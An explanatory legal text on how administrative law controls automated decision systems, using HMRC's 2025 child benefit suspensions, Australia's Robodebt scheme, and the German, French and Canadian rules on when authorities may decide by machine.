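# Administrative law and human control of automated decision systems

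## What administrative law can require of machines that decide

Administrative law is the part of public law that limits how public authorities may use their powers and lets others enforce those limits. These authorities grant benefits, collect taxes, license drivers and inspect factories, and they now do part of this work with automated decision systems. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or an action in the world, or that produces output on which someone bases a decision. A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Companies also use such systems in cars, hospitals and stock exchanges, where public authorities act as regulators. Legislators and judges developed most of the legal instruments with human decision-makers in mind, and a single case shows most of the practical difficulties of applying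 them to software.

### One suspended benefit

*Families criticise the cost of fixing errors over child benefit* (O'Carroll, 2025) describes the case of a British mother it calls Sally. In July 2024 she was at the departure gate with her partner and three children, about to fly to Italy on holiday, when one of the children had an epileptic seizure. The family never boarded. About 16 months later HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, wrote that it was stopping her payments for all three children because its records showed a one-way flight out of the country.

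The records came from the Home Office, the interior ministry, which holds the passenger details that airlines send before departure. The ministry matched them against a list of Child Benefit claimants and returned the names of people who seemed to have left the country and not come back. HMRC then suspended the payments and asked for proof of residence. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reports 23,794 suspensions between August and October 2025. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that by late July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible, and had protected some £60 million of public money. HMRC maintains that it used no automated decision-making because staff made each suspension by hand, but they based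 each one on the output of the match.

HMRC could have prevented Sally's letter, and the process it used in its 2024 pilot might well have done so. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, and they dropped 12% of the matches on that ground. In May 2025 a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff moved this check to the end of the process, because HMRC had only temporary staff available and thought the check was too complicated for them. No senior official was responsible for the programme, so nobody above the workshop had to approve the change. A cross-government board had approved the data-sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches, and HMRC did not tell it about the change.

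HMRC itself stopped the exercise at the end of October, after press reports, questions from members of Parliament and a rise in calls from claimants. It also reversed suspensions by running a simplified payroll check on the suspended cases, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and by letting other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone route probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible, and the number of wrongful suspensions, though large, is not exact.

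### Two directions

Administrative law applies to automated systems in two ways. The first is through the state's regulation of technology that private firms build and run, as when an agency decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy*, Chesterman (2019) uses "regulation" in this sense to mean public control of a set of activities through rules, standards or supervised self-regulation. He worries that an activity could escape the control of every public body because a machine now performs it.

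Administrative law binds the state when it uses software itself. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of principles for its member states, starts from the premise that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Authorities should therefore treat a decision made through an algorithm as if officials had made it, and so should private bodies that carry out public functions. Wolswinkel's *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI* (2022) gathered reports from 24 European states and found few administrative statutes about automated decisions, partly because data protection law already covers much of the subject. Where statutes are lacking, courts rely on general principles.

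The two directions overlap. When a regulator refuses a car maker a permit, it exercises public power over the firm, and the firm can demand that it do so lawfully.

### Three senses of autonomy

People often call these systems autonomous. The word covers three different things, and each of them upsets a different legal assumption.

An automated system can act with no person in control at that moment. Much law assumes that somebody is in charge, since otherwise there is nobody to instruct or blame. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver in the seat, who was its driver in the legal sense, but for practical purposes nobody was driving. As Chesterman recounts, the software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the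 car needed to brake, but emergency braking was switched off to avoid erratic behaviour, and the system had no means of alerting the safety driver. Police concluded that the safety driver had most likely been watching a television show.

Autonomy can also mean acting in ways the maker did not specify. A program that learns from data sets its own weights for the factors it uses, and Wolswinkel notes that some of those factors may be legally irrelevant or forbidden. Approval before sale and the legal test of foreseeable harm both assume that whoever has examined a design knows how the product will behave, and learning from data undermines that assumption. HMRC's exercise only matched records and did not learn from data, but it still surprised HMRC. The period of travel history in the match grew from 12 months to five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share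 of claimants matched had stayed about the same. Inspecting the matching rule would have revealed the change, which may not be true of a similar change in a learned model.

The remaining sense is deciding a matter that the law entrusts to an official. Legislators often leave officials discretion, the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes, and assume that they will use it on the facts of the case. Many legal systems forbid an authority to hand such a power to someone else. English law also forbids it to "fetter" its discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it cannot consider an exception. Some scholars whom Wolswinkel reviews conclude that automation is lawful only if officials can show that their oversight was more than token, meaning that they had the authority and competence to change the outcome and considered all the relevant data. But consistency also matters. Lawyers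 increasingly accept firm policies so long as there is room for unusual cases, and software applies a policy very consistently.

Benefits seem well suited to such consistency. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021) observe in *Regulation and Policy* that tax and social security rules aim to minimise discretion and often come down to calculations on data the agency already holds. They also warn that strict application can defeat a scheme's purpose, for instance when a claimant in real need falls outside the wording. HMRC's payroll check supports their warning. HMRC describes Child Benefit as a "fairly simple" benefit, yet to tell whether a job showed residence in Britain, its staff had to weigh gaps in pay, occupational pensions, international employers and company directorships. After HMRC moved that check, a person still made each suspension, but with much less information.

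### Instruments before, during and after a decision

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that English administrative law treats a decision as a process that begins before the outcome and continues into its consequences. The instruments of control apply at different stages of this process, give power to different parties, and depend on different information.

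| When | Instrument | Who holds the power | What information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Licence | A regulator that can refuse | Test results, design, intended use |
| | Conformity assessment | The maker or an outside testing body | The legal requirements and evidence that the product meets them |
| | Registration | The authority that keeps the list | Who runs the system, where and for what |
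| | Impact assessment | The organisation that plans to use the system | Who will feel the effects, likely errors, alternatives |
| During use | Human oversight | The operator's staff | Live signals, a timely warning, a control that works |
| | Inspection | An oversight body | Access to records, data and staff |
| | Reporting | An oversight body that can demand reports | Incidents, error counts, changes to the system |
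| | Stop order | An oversight body or a court | Quick evidence of danger or breach |
| After a decision | Reasons | The person affected, who can demand them | The facts and the rule behind the outcome |
| | Human review | An official who can change the outcome | The file, and evidence from outside the software |
| | Appeal | A tribunal or higher authority | The file and the claimant's own evidence |
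| | Judicial review | A court | A record of how the authority reached its decision |
| | Penalty | A regulator or a court | Proof of a breach and of who committed it |

A licence is permission from a public authority without which an activity is unlawful. In *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, Black and Murray (2019) examine when states have required licences for new technology. The usual grounds were a scarce or shared resource, a systemic risk, or a risk of deep regret such as loss of life. Radio depended on limited airwaves, and governments met in Berlin to regulate it in 1906, ten years after Marconi's first demonstration. Telephones ran on copper wire, which had no such limit, and went unregulated in America until 1910, 34 years after Bell's patent. Safety has since become the main ground. Medicines and driverless cars need approval in advance, while the internet developed without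 it. On these criteria, software that decides benefits claims would seldom need a licence, although some lawyers want certain algorithms to be licensed as drugs are.

The other instruments that apply before a system is used are weaker. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Registration is a duty to notify an authority or enter a public list, and it is effectively a licence if the authority can refuse the entry. In an impact assessment, the organisation that wants to use a system forecasts whom it will affect and how.

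HMRC had several such safeguards. It ran a pilot, won the board's approval and wrote an equality impact assessment, in which it predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants making up less than 1% of recipients. But the evidence was about an earlier version of the system. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries involved ineligible claims, but the payroll check was in place then. The workshop had already moved that check when HMRC asked the board in June 2025 to make the scheme permanent. Prior approval covers only what the approver examined, and it loses most of its value unless the operator must report later changes. The board has since introduced an annual check in which departments declare such changes.

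Once a system is running, two kinds of human involvement matter, and lawmakers and companies easily confuse them. In human oversight, a person monitors the system and can intervene or stop it, but does not decide each case. In human review, a person decides the individual case, or decides it again. The safety driver in Tempe was there for oversight and needed an alarm and a few seconds to react. An HMRC officer who suspends or reconsiders a claim is doing review and needs time and some evidence besides the match. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led people to reject it, threatens both oversight and review.

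The oversight body is a public authority outside the operator, with legal powers to inspect, order, restrict or penalise. It depends heavily on the operator's records. Cobbe and colleagues argue that explanations of a model's inner workings often omit what an auditor or a court wants to know: who commissioned the system, who tested it, who changed it and why. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where nobody kept a record because nobody thought it would matter. HMRC, for example, could not tell the auditors how many claimants had received its 14-page form of more than 70 questions, or how long it took on average to restore a payment. Cobbe and colleagues add that disclosing everything does not solve the problem, since an investigator can be overwhelmed by the volume.

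After the decision, the claimant gets reasons and can ask for human review, then appeal. An appeal body can usually replace the first decision with its own. In judicial review, a court asks only whether the authority acted lawfully, and normally sends an unlawful decision back to the authority to decide again. These remedies change outcomes. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an article on the investigative news site The Detail, reports that appeals overturned around 14% of the findings of ineligibility in HMRC's pilot.

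They are also slow, which is why the Council of Europe's principles include interim protection, which safeguards a person's position while a challenge is pending. HMRC instead stopped payments when it opened an enquiry, so eligible parents went without the money while they gathered bank statements. Since March 2026 claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

### Harm to one person and harm to many

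Remedies after a decision mostly depend on somebody complaining, which suits individual harm. Sally lost an identifiable payment, knew that the stated reason was false and had someone to write to. Complaints are less suited to societal risk, which comes from many errors, each too small to be worth challenging, or from one systemic failure that affects everybody who depends on the system. An official who misreads a travel record wrongs one family, but software repeats the mistake until someone changes it. Errors were repeated this way in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts without human checks.

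Total complaints about Child Benefit, which is £27.05 a week for a first child, did not rise while HMRC was suspending thousands of payments. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. But some 14,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended, so the low figures reflect how few people pursue redress more than how few suffered. The telephone calls were the useful signal, and HMRC was counting them, but its performance measures covered ineligible claims and losses prevented.

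Some failures are invisible to individual complainants. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry were eligible, or 90%, against about 61% overall. Many people there fly out from a local airport and come home through Dublin and over the land border, where the Home Office has no data. Each claimant could prove her own residence, but the next traveller would still get the same letter. Only someone with all the cases in view could find the pattern and take the route out of the match, as HMRC eventually did. For this reason, Cobbe and colleagues object to approaches that rely on the subjects of decisions to understand and challenge the models. Wolswinkel also questions whether stronger rights at the end of the process are enough for complex systems. Individual rights remain necessary, since claimants exposed the fault by telephone, but someone has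 to collect their reports.

### Four questions for every case

Any arrangement for controlling a system, whether a car permit, a trading halt or an appeal tribunal, has to establish who can say no and on what evidence. At HMRC, a workshop was able to remove a safeguard, and nobody had the job of refusing. An internal document that The Detail obtained contained a forecast that 64% of the suspended claims would prove ineligible. In January 2026 HMRC told Parliament that at least 71% of the suspensions had been wrong, and in March it revised that figure to around 60%.

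Human control also depends on how quickly an agency acts and who checks its work. HMRC realised around the middle of October 2025 that it had to act, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, its highest weekly total and more than a fifth of all those it opened. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 and the National Audit Office in June 2026, but neither had been monitoring the suspensions as HMRC issued them. The first outsiders to ask about them were journalists and members of Parliament.

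## Robodebt: Australian welfare debts raised without human checks

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits through its agency Centrelink, used the Robodebt scheme to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The scheme ran for more than four years, from July 2015 to November 2019, whereas HMRC stopped its benefit suspensions after about three months. Government lawyers had doubted the legality of Robodebt's central calculation before the scheme began. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

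### A year's pay divided by 26

Australian law requires unemployment and similar benefits to be calculated separately for each fortnight. A recipient gets the full rate for a fortnight with no earnings and little or nothing for one with high earnings. Recipients therefore reported their pay every fortnight. The Australian Taxation Office, by contrast, held the total that each employer had paid them over the tax year.

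DHS matched the two sets of records and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If someone did not reply, or gave incomplete information, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and claimed back the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and has no income for the other 16. She claims benefit only for those 16 and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 pay evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Assume benefit rules close to those in 2016 for a single adult on Newstart, the main unemployment payment. The full rate is about A$530 a fortnight. The first A$104 of fortnightly earnings doesn't reduce the benefit, each dollar from there to A$254 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above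 that by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 therefore cuts the benefit by A$522.60 (A$75 plus A$447.60), to about A$7. Over 16 fortnights the department would claim back A$8,361.60, nearly everything she had received, although she owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay hardly varies. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. DHS had evidence of the problem from the start. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, a digest of the public inquiry's July 2023 report.

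### The checks that staff had made

Before 2015, DHS seldom used averaging. When it did, the recipient had usually agreed, and staff had other information suggesting that the pay had been regular. A compliance officer investigated each case, checked the discrepancy and contacted the people involved.

The scheme removed these checks in two stages. From July 2015 staff still handled the cases, but they used averaging far more often. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* describes how DHS launched the Online Compliance Intervention in July 2016, which automated much of the officers' work. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that this phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". No one considered whether a person's annual total reflected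 their income in a particular fortnight, or checked the result before the letter went out.

Recipients now had to do the checking. One of them told a Senate inquiry about a debt of A$3,154.11 that came with no calculation. Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts* records this person's summary of the department's message as "pay it or prove you don't owe it". In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not reply, far more than the department had assumed in its budget, and averaging was the default in such cases. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* reports that the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week in late 2016 and early 2017. Staff had previously calculated about 20,000 debts a year.

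After heavy press criticism in early 2017, the minister restored a manual step before any calculation by averaging. This did little good, because an officer's involvement could not make a debt lawful if the annual total was still the only evidence. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists 220,439 reviews in the online system before 2017 and 928,751 in the two programmes that followed it, so about four in five came later.

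In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, Sheehy and Ng propose a popular remedy, in which computers may approve benefit claims but a human administrator reviews every negative decision. This rule would have sent every Robodebt notice to a human reviewer, but the reviewer would also have needed payslips to check the debt, or the power to drop the case if there were none.

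### Four years of warnings

In 2014 the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits law and policy, received internal advice that a debt derived from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 DSS officials told DHS that the proposal needed a change in the law, which would have put averaging before Parliament. DHS instead removed references to averaging from its description of the plan, and the Cabinet submission of March 2015 stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission concluded that one senior DHS official had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that the social services minister, who had earlier been briefed on the need for legislation, should have asked why the submission now said otherwise.

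The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017. DSS at first withheld the 2014 advice. It later provided the advice with a new opinion defending averaging as a last resort, and falsely assured the Ombudsman that DHS had adjusted the process to meet DSS's concerns. The Ombudsman gave considerable weight to a letter in which the head of DSS vouched for the scheme's legality. In April 2017 the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability and transparency, but both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. The Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* called the debts accurate decisions on the information that DHS had at the time. The legal problem was that this information could not establish a debt, though the sums may well have been accurate.

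Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was not sufficient evidence of a debt. DHS neither appealed nor changed its practice. Carney argues that the department avoided appeals so that the public would not learn of such rulings. He decided Robodebt cases as a tribunal member and so is not a detached observer, but the departmental record supports him. When one of his rulings reached the new head of DHS in 2018, she asked her chief lawyer whether the department had made an error, and the lawyer said it had not.

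Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 of the debts reached the tribunal, which would be roughly 400 cases. A recipient first had to go through an internal review, and nobody knows how many gave up there. DHS had not labelled Robodebt cases in its files, so finding the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission meant searching by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. Many people never thought of appealing. Sheehy and Ng note that recipients assumed a person had calculated and checked the amount.

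Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, also wrote to the head of DHS in January 2017 to warn of flaws in the process. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a critical report that year, but the department never took delivery of it. By July 2017 the minister for human services knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor.

### The Amato case and the bill

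On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court held that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. DHS had no evidence of what the claimant had actually earned each fortnight, so its decision was irrational in the legal sense. That month, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

A class action followed, and in 2021 the Federal Court judge handling its settlement described Robodebt as a massive failure of public administration. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion in debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved that settlement on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the full cost of the 2025 settlement at A$548.5 million and the total cost of the scheme at A$2.4 billion. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that Parliament passed a tax exemption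 for the compensation in September 2026, which is to benefit about 125,000 people.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It was dismayed at how little the ombudsman, the tribunal and the government's own legal oversight bodies had hindered the scheme. Judicial review eventually succeeded, but only because the scheme was unlawful. Carney doubts that, without a change of government, traditional administrative law checks would have ended a similar scheme that was lawful but based on a blatant factual or mathematical error.

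### Dividing by 26 is not machine learning

Robodebt applied a rule that programmers had written in advance, not one learned from data, and anyone with a calculator could have reproduced a debt. A law that applies only to AI might therefore not have protected the half a million people affected, depending on how it defined AI. Carney cites a Senate committee's definition of AI as a system that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions "without explicit programming", which excludes Robodebt's averaging. Sheehy and Ng define AI broadly enough to include fixed rules, so they count Robodebt as an AI system.

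Lawmakers can avoid the problem by defining the decision process instead of the technology. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* covers any computer system that makes an administrative decision, recommends one, guides an official through the facts or automates part of the fact-finding. That would include HMRC's travel match, where staff made each suspension by hand. Carney's working definition excludes software that only aids an official, and an agency could get around such a definition by having someone approve each result.

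### Whose decision it is

If no official works out a debt, it may be unclear whether anyone with legal power has made a decision. Australian statutes commonly solve this with a deeming clause, which lets a minister or agency head arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions and treats each one as that person's own decision. The recipient can then appeal it as she would an official's decision. Parliament has usually passed these clauses with very little debate.

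A deeming clause supplies a decision-maker but no evidence, so it would not have made the debt in *Amato* valid. It is also risky where the law calls for judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), for departments that want federal bills drafted, requires express legislative authority whenever a system itself makes a decision under an Act. Senate committees then examine whether the decision involves discretion and whether the software might fetter it.

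A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, tested this scrutiny. Barlow reported in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that the proposed text expressly allowed automation of discretionary and evaluative decisions. Parliament passed the bill in August. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) describes government denials about automation around that time.

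### Reform up to late 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two proposals specifically about automated decisions. The first was a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, under which people affected would have a clear path to review, departments would explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was a new or expanded body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

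Publishing the business rules would probably have helped most in Robodebt's case, because the flaw was visible in one line of arithmetic. The monitoring body's value is harder to judge. The Commission wanted it to examine technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability, but did not list legality, the question the Ombudsman had got wrong. The body would also depend on honest answers from departments. The Commission addressed that weakness separately by proposing a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information and a statutory duty on officials to assist.

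Both proposals asked the government only to "consider" acting, so it could accept them without promising a law. It accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle, but rejected the Commission's further call to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework for automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government again announced that it would develop one, Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

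On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes it as carrying out both proposals, with mandatory transparency, human oversight and rights of review. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site. An article on Kate Chaney MP's page *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) calls government support unlikely while ministers prepare their own safeguards.

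Parliament has done more to reform appeals. A 2024 Act replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, whose leaders can send important cases to a special panel and refer systemic faults to ministers and department heads. Agencies have three months to report what they have done about a referral, but nothing guarantees that they will fix the fault. The first referral concerned benefits staff who had assigned earnings to the wrong fortnights. The Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government had revived on the Commission's advice, declined to investigate the matter. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they use computer programs for decisions that significantly affect people, but not how the programs work.

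Another welfare system has already shown the limits of these changes. The Targeted Compliance Framework automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and it cancelled some benefits in ways that did not match the legislation. Carney dates the illegality from April 2022 and notes that the tribunal neither detected nor referred it. The employment department paused the penalties itself, but very late. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) reported in October that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week. The department pointed to IT changes and better staff training, but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

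## When a public authority may decide by machine: Germany, France and Canada

Australia's deeming clauses settle only whose decision a computer's output is. Germany, France and Canada have general rules on which decisions a computer may make, and each country applies a different test. In Germany, the answer depends on the kind of legal question the authority has to decide. In France, the authority must be able to explain how the algorithm reached its result. Canada's federal government scores each system for risk and requires a human decision above a certain score.

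### Germany: no discretion and no margin of judgement

Since January 2017, section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a binding individual decision entirely by automatic means if a statute or regulation permits automation for that type of decision. The authority must also have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose the outcome, for example by providing that it "may" waive a debt. It has a margin of judgement when the courts largely leave it to assess whether the statutory conditions for an outcome are met. German courts usually decide for themselves whether the facts fall under a vague statutory term, and they allow a margin of judgement only in a few fields, such as exam marking and the appraisal of civil servants.

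Since another law must permit the automation, an agency cannot switch a programme over to software on its own initiative, the way Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt. Once the system is running, section 24 of the same Act requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person reports, even if the automatic procedure would not pick them up. In practice the online form needs somewhere to enter such facts, and an official has to read them. The duty is less useful to people who don't know which facts matter.

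Tax assessment is the main use of full automation, because tax law fixes the amount once the facts are known. It has its own procedural statute, the Fiscal Code, which similarly lets tax offices assess a return automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle it. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. Software also picks out risky returns for officials to examine. The Code requires tax offices to send officials a random sample as well, which can turn up errors that the risk rules were not designed to find.

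Finland adopted a version of the German approach in May 2023. A Finnish authority may automate a decision if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The authority can therefore automate part of a case, whereas section 35a sorts decisions by type. People must write the processing rules in advance on the basis of the law, so authorities may not use models that derive their rules from data. Anyone who does not get what they asked for must be able to have the decision reconsidered free of charge.

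### France: an algorithm the authority can explain

In 2018 the French Parliament passed a bill that adapted the country's data protection law to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and let authorities take individual decisions solely on the basis of an algorithm. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect. The senators argued that officials would hand their power to assess cases over to software that set its own rules.

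The Council upheld the provision on 12 June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the authority would still be applying rules and criteria it had fixed beforehand, but it relied on several conditions. The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for the decision. The person affected must be able to ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority may not then rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

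The remaining condition, which concerns machine learning, requires the authority to control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

The French test does not exclude every learned model. An authority can train a model once, then freeze and approve it, so that it no longer revises its own rules. But the authority would still have to give a detailed explanation, which it could probably do for a short decision tree but would struggle to do for a large neural network. The French test is stricter than the German one about technology, because section 35a does not mention learning. It is more lenient about subject matter, because it allows an authority to automate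 a discretionary decision if it has first turned its criteria into rules.

### Canada: a score for each system

Canada's federal rules come from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and covers any technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgement. The directive is an internal instruction, not a statute, so the Treasury Board decides the consequences for a department that ignores it.

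According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score, a summary or a data match. Matching of travel records like HMRC's would therefore be covered. The directive does not cover software that only calculates, or applies straightforward criteria set by law. Germany limits full automation to much the same kind of work. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt under its own statute, so the directive does not reach tax administration, the field in which Germany automates most.

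A department begins by completing the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the design stage. This questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The department answers the questions itself, does so again before launch and publishes the final result. The percentage of risk points determines the impact level, which determines what the department must do. The table gives the main duties in the directive's 2023 text.

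| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Plain-language notice | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | Notice and a published description | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | Notice and a published description | A person | Treasury Board |

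The reviewers may be academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations, contractors or government experts. The department must publish their review or a summary of it, or instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The duty to explain also grows with the impact level. For the lowest-impact systems, the department need only post a general explanation of common results on a website, but for high-impact systems it must explain each refusal to the person concerned.

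### One point decides who decides

Suppose a federal department builds software to decide who may run a kiosk in a national park, and the department's answers to the questionnaire produce the following risk score.

| Area | Maximum | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 95 |

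A risk score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. But a department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its risk score. That threshold is 61.6 points, so 61 is not enough and the department needs 62. The deduction lowers the risk score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and moves the system to Level II, where the software may refuse applicants on its own.

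The deduction therefore removes the requirement for a human decision for any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 points. Above that range, a Level III system stays at Level III. Systems with raw scores from about 129 to 149 points drop from Level IV to Level III and so avoid the second reviewer and the Treasury Board's approval, though a person must still decide.

The deduction rewards departments for building audit trails and a proper appeal process. These reduce risk, but they work mostly after a refusal, while the duty that the deduction removes applies before one. The points also measure safety unevenly. De-risking measures alone carry 67 of the 77 safeguard points, so a department can reach the threshold without consulting anybody. The impact section, which covers rights, health and income, carries fewer risk points than the section on data. A department that does not know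 the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question, not knowing counts the same as finding no risk.

The Secretariat adds that taking the measures required at a level does not change the level. For instance, a department that appoints a human decision-maker because Level III requires one cannot then claim Level II. The deduction is based on the safeguards the department reports in the questionnaire.

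### Revision and compliance

The government last revised the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the main changes concerned transparency, the accountability of senior officials, and testing and monitoring. The questionnaire also grew from 85 questions to 106. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on applying an American risk framework in Canada, reports that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

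There is no good figure for how many departments comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to remedy this by having a senior official in each department sign a compliance report and having the Secretariat publish an annual summary. The government's list of adopted changes includes senior accountability but not the summary.

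The available numbers give only a rough picture. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The list includes early research projects and tools that make no decisions about anyone, so dividing the number of published assessments by 400 would not give a compliance rate. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to publish their assessments and that some have. In 2024 the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department. That department may use more of this software than others, or be better at publishing its assessments.

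A longer register might not help the people the systems affect. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) argue that the register describes the systems in technical terms with little social context, making them look like reliable tools rather than decisions that someone might dispute. They call this "visibility without contestability". In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promises a second version of the register, revised in response to users' comments, by the end of 2026.

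### The same kiosk under three tests

The three tests can all be applied to a hypothetical case from a comparative study. A Ms Tramp asks her local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program analyses population density, traffic, the local economy and her own circumstances, and produces a negative opinion. The authority refuses the licence, stating only that it "would be contrary to the public interest", and will not let her see the program. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, analyse the case under Austrian and Chinese law, and other lawyers do so for their own legal systems.

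Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, who wrote the German answer, find the refusal unlawful under section 35a. The program weighed competing factors, which they consider an exercise of discretion that belongs to officials. Their answer treats the refusal as fully automated, although on the stated facts an authority adopted the program's opinion. If that adoption was a real decision by an official, section 35a does not apply. Ms Tramp could still argue that the authority had never exercised its discretion. A court would then have to find out whether the official did more than copy the opinion, because otherwise an authority could avoid section 35a just by having an official sign what the program produced.

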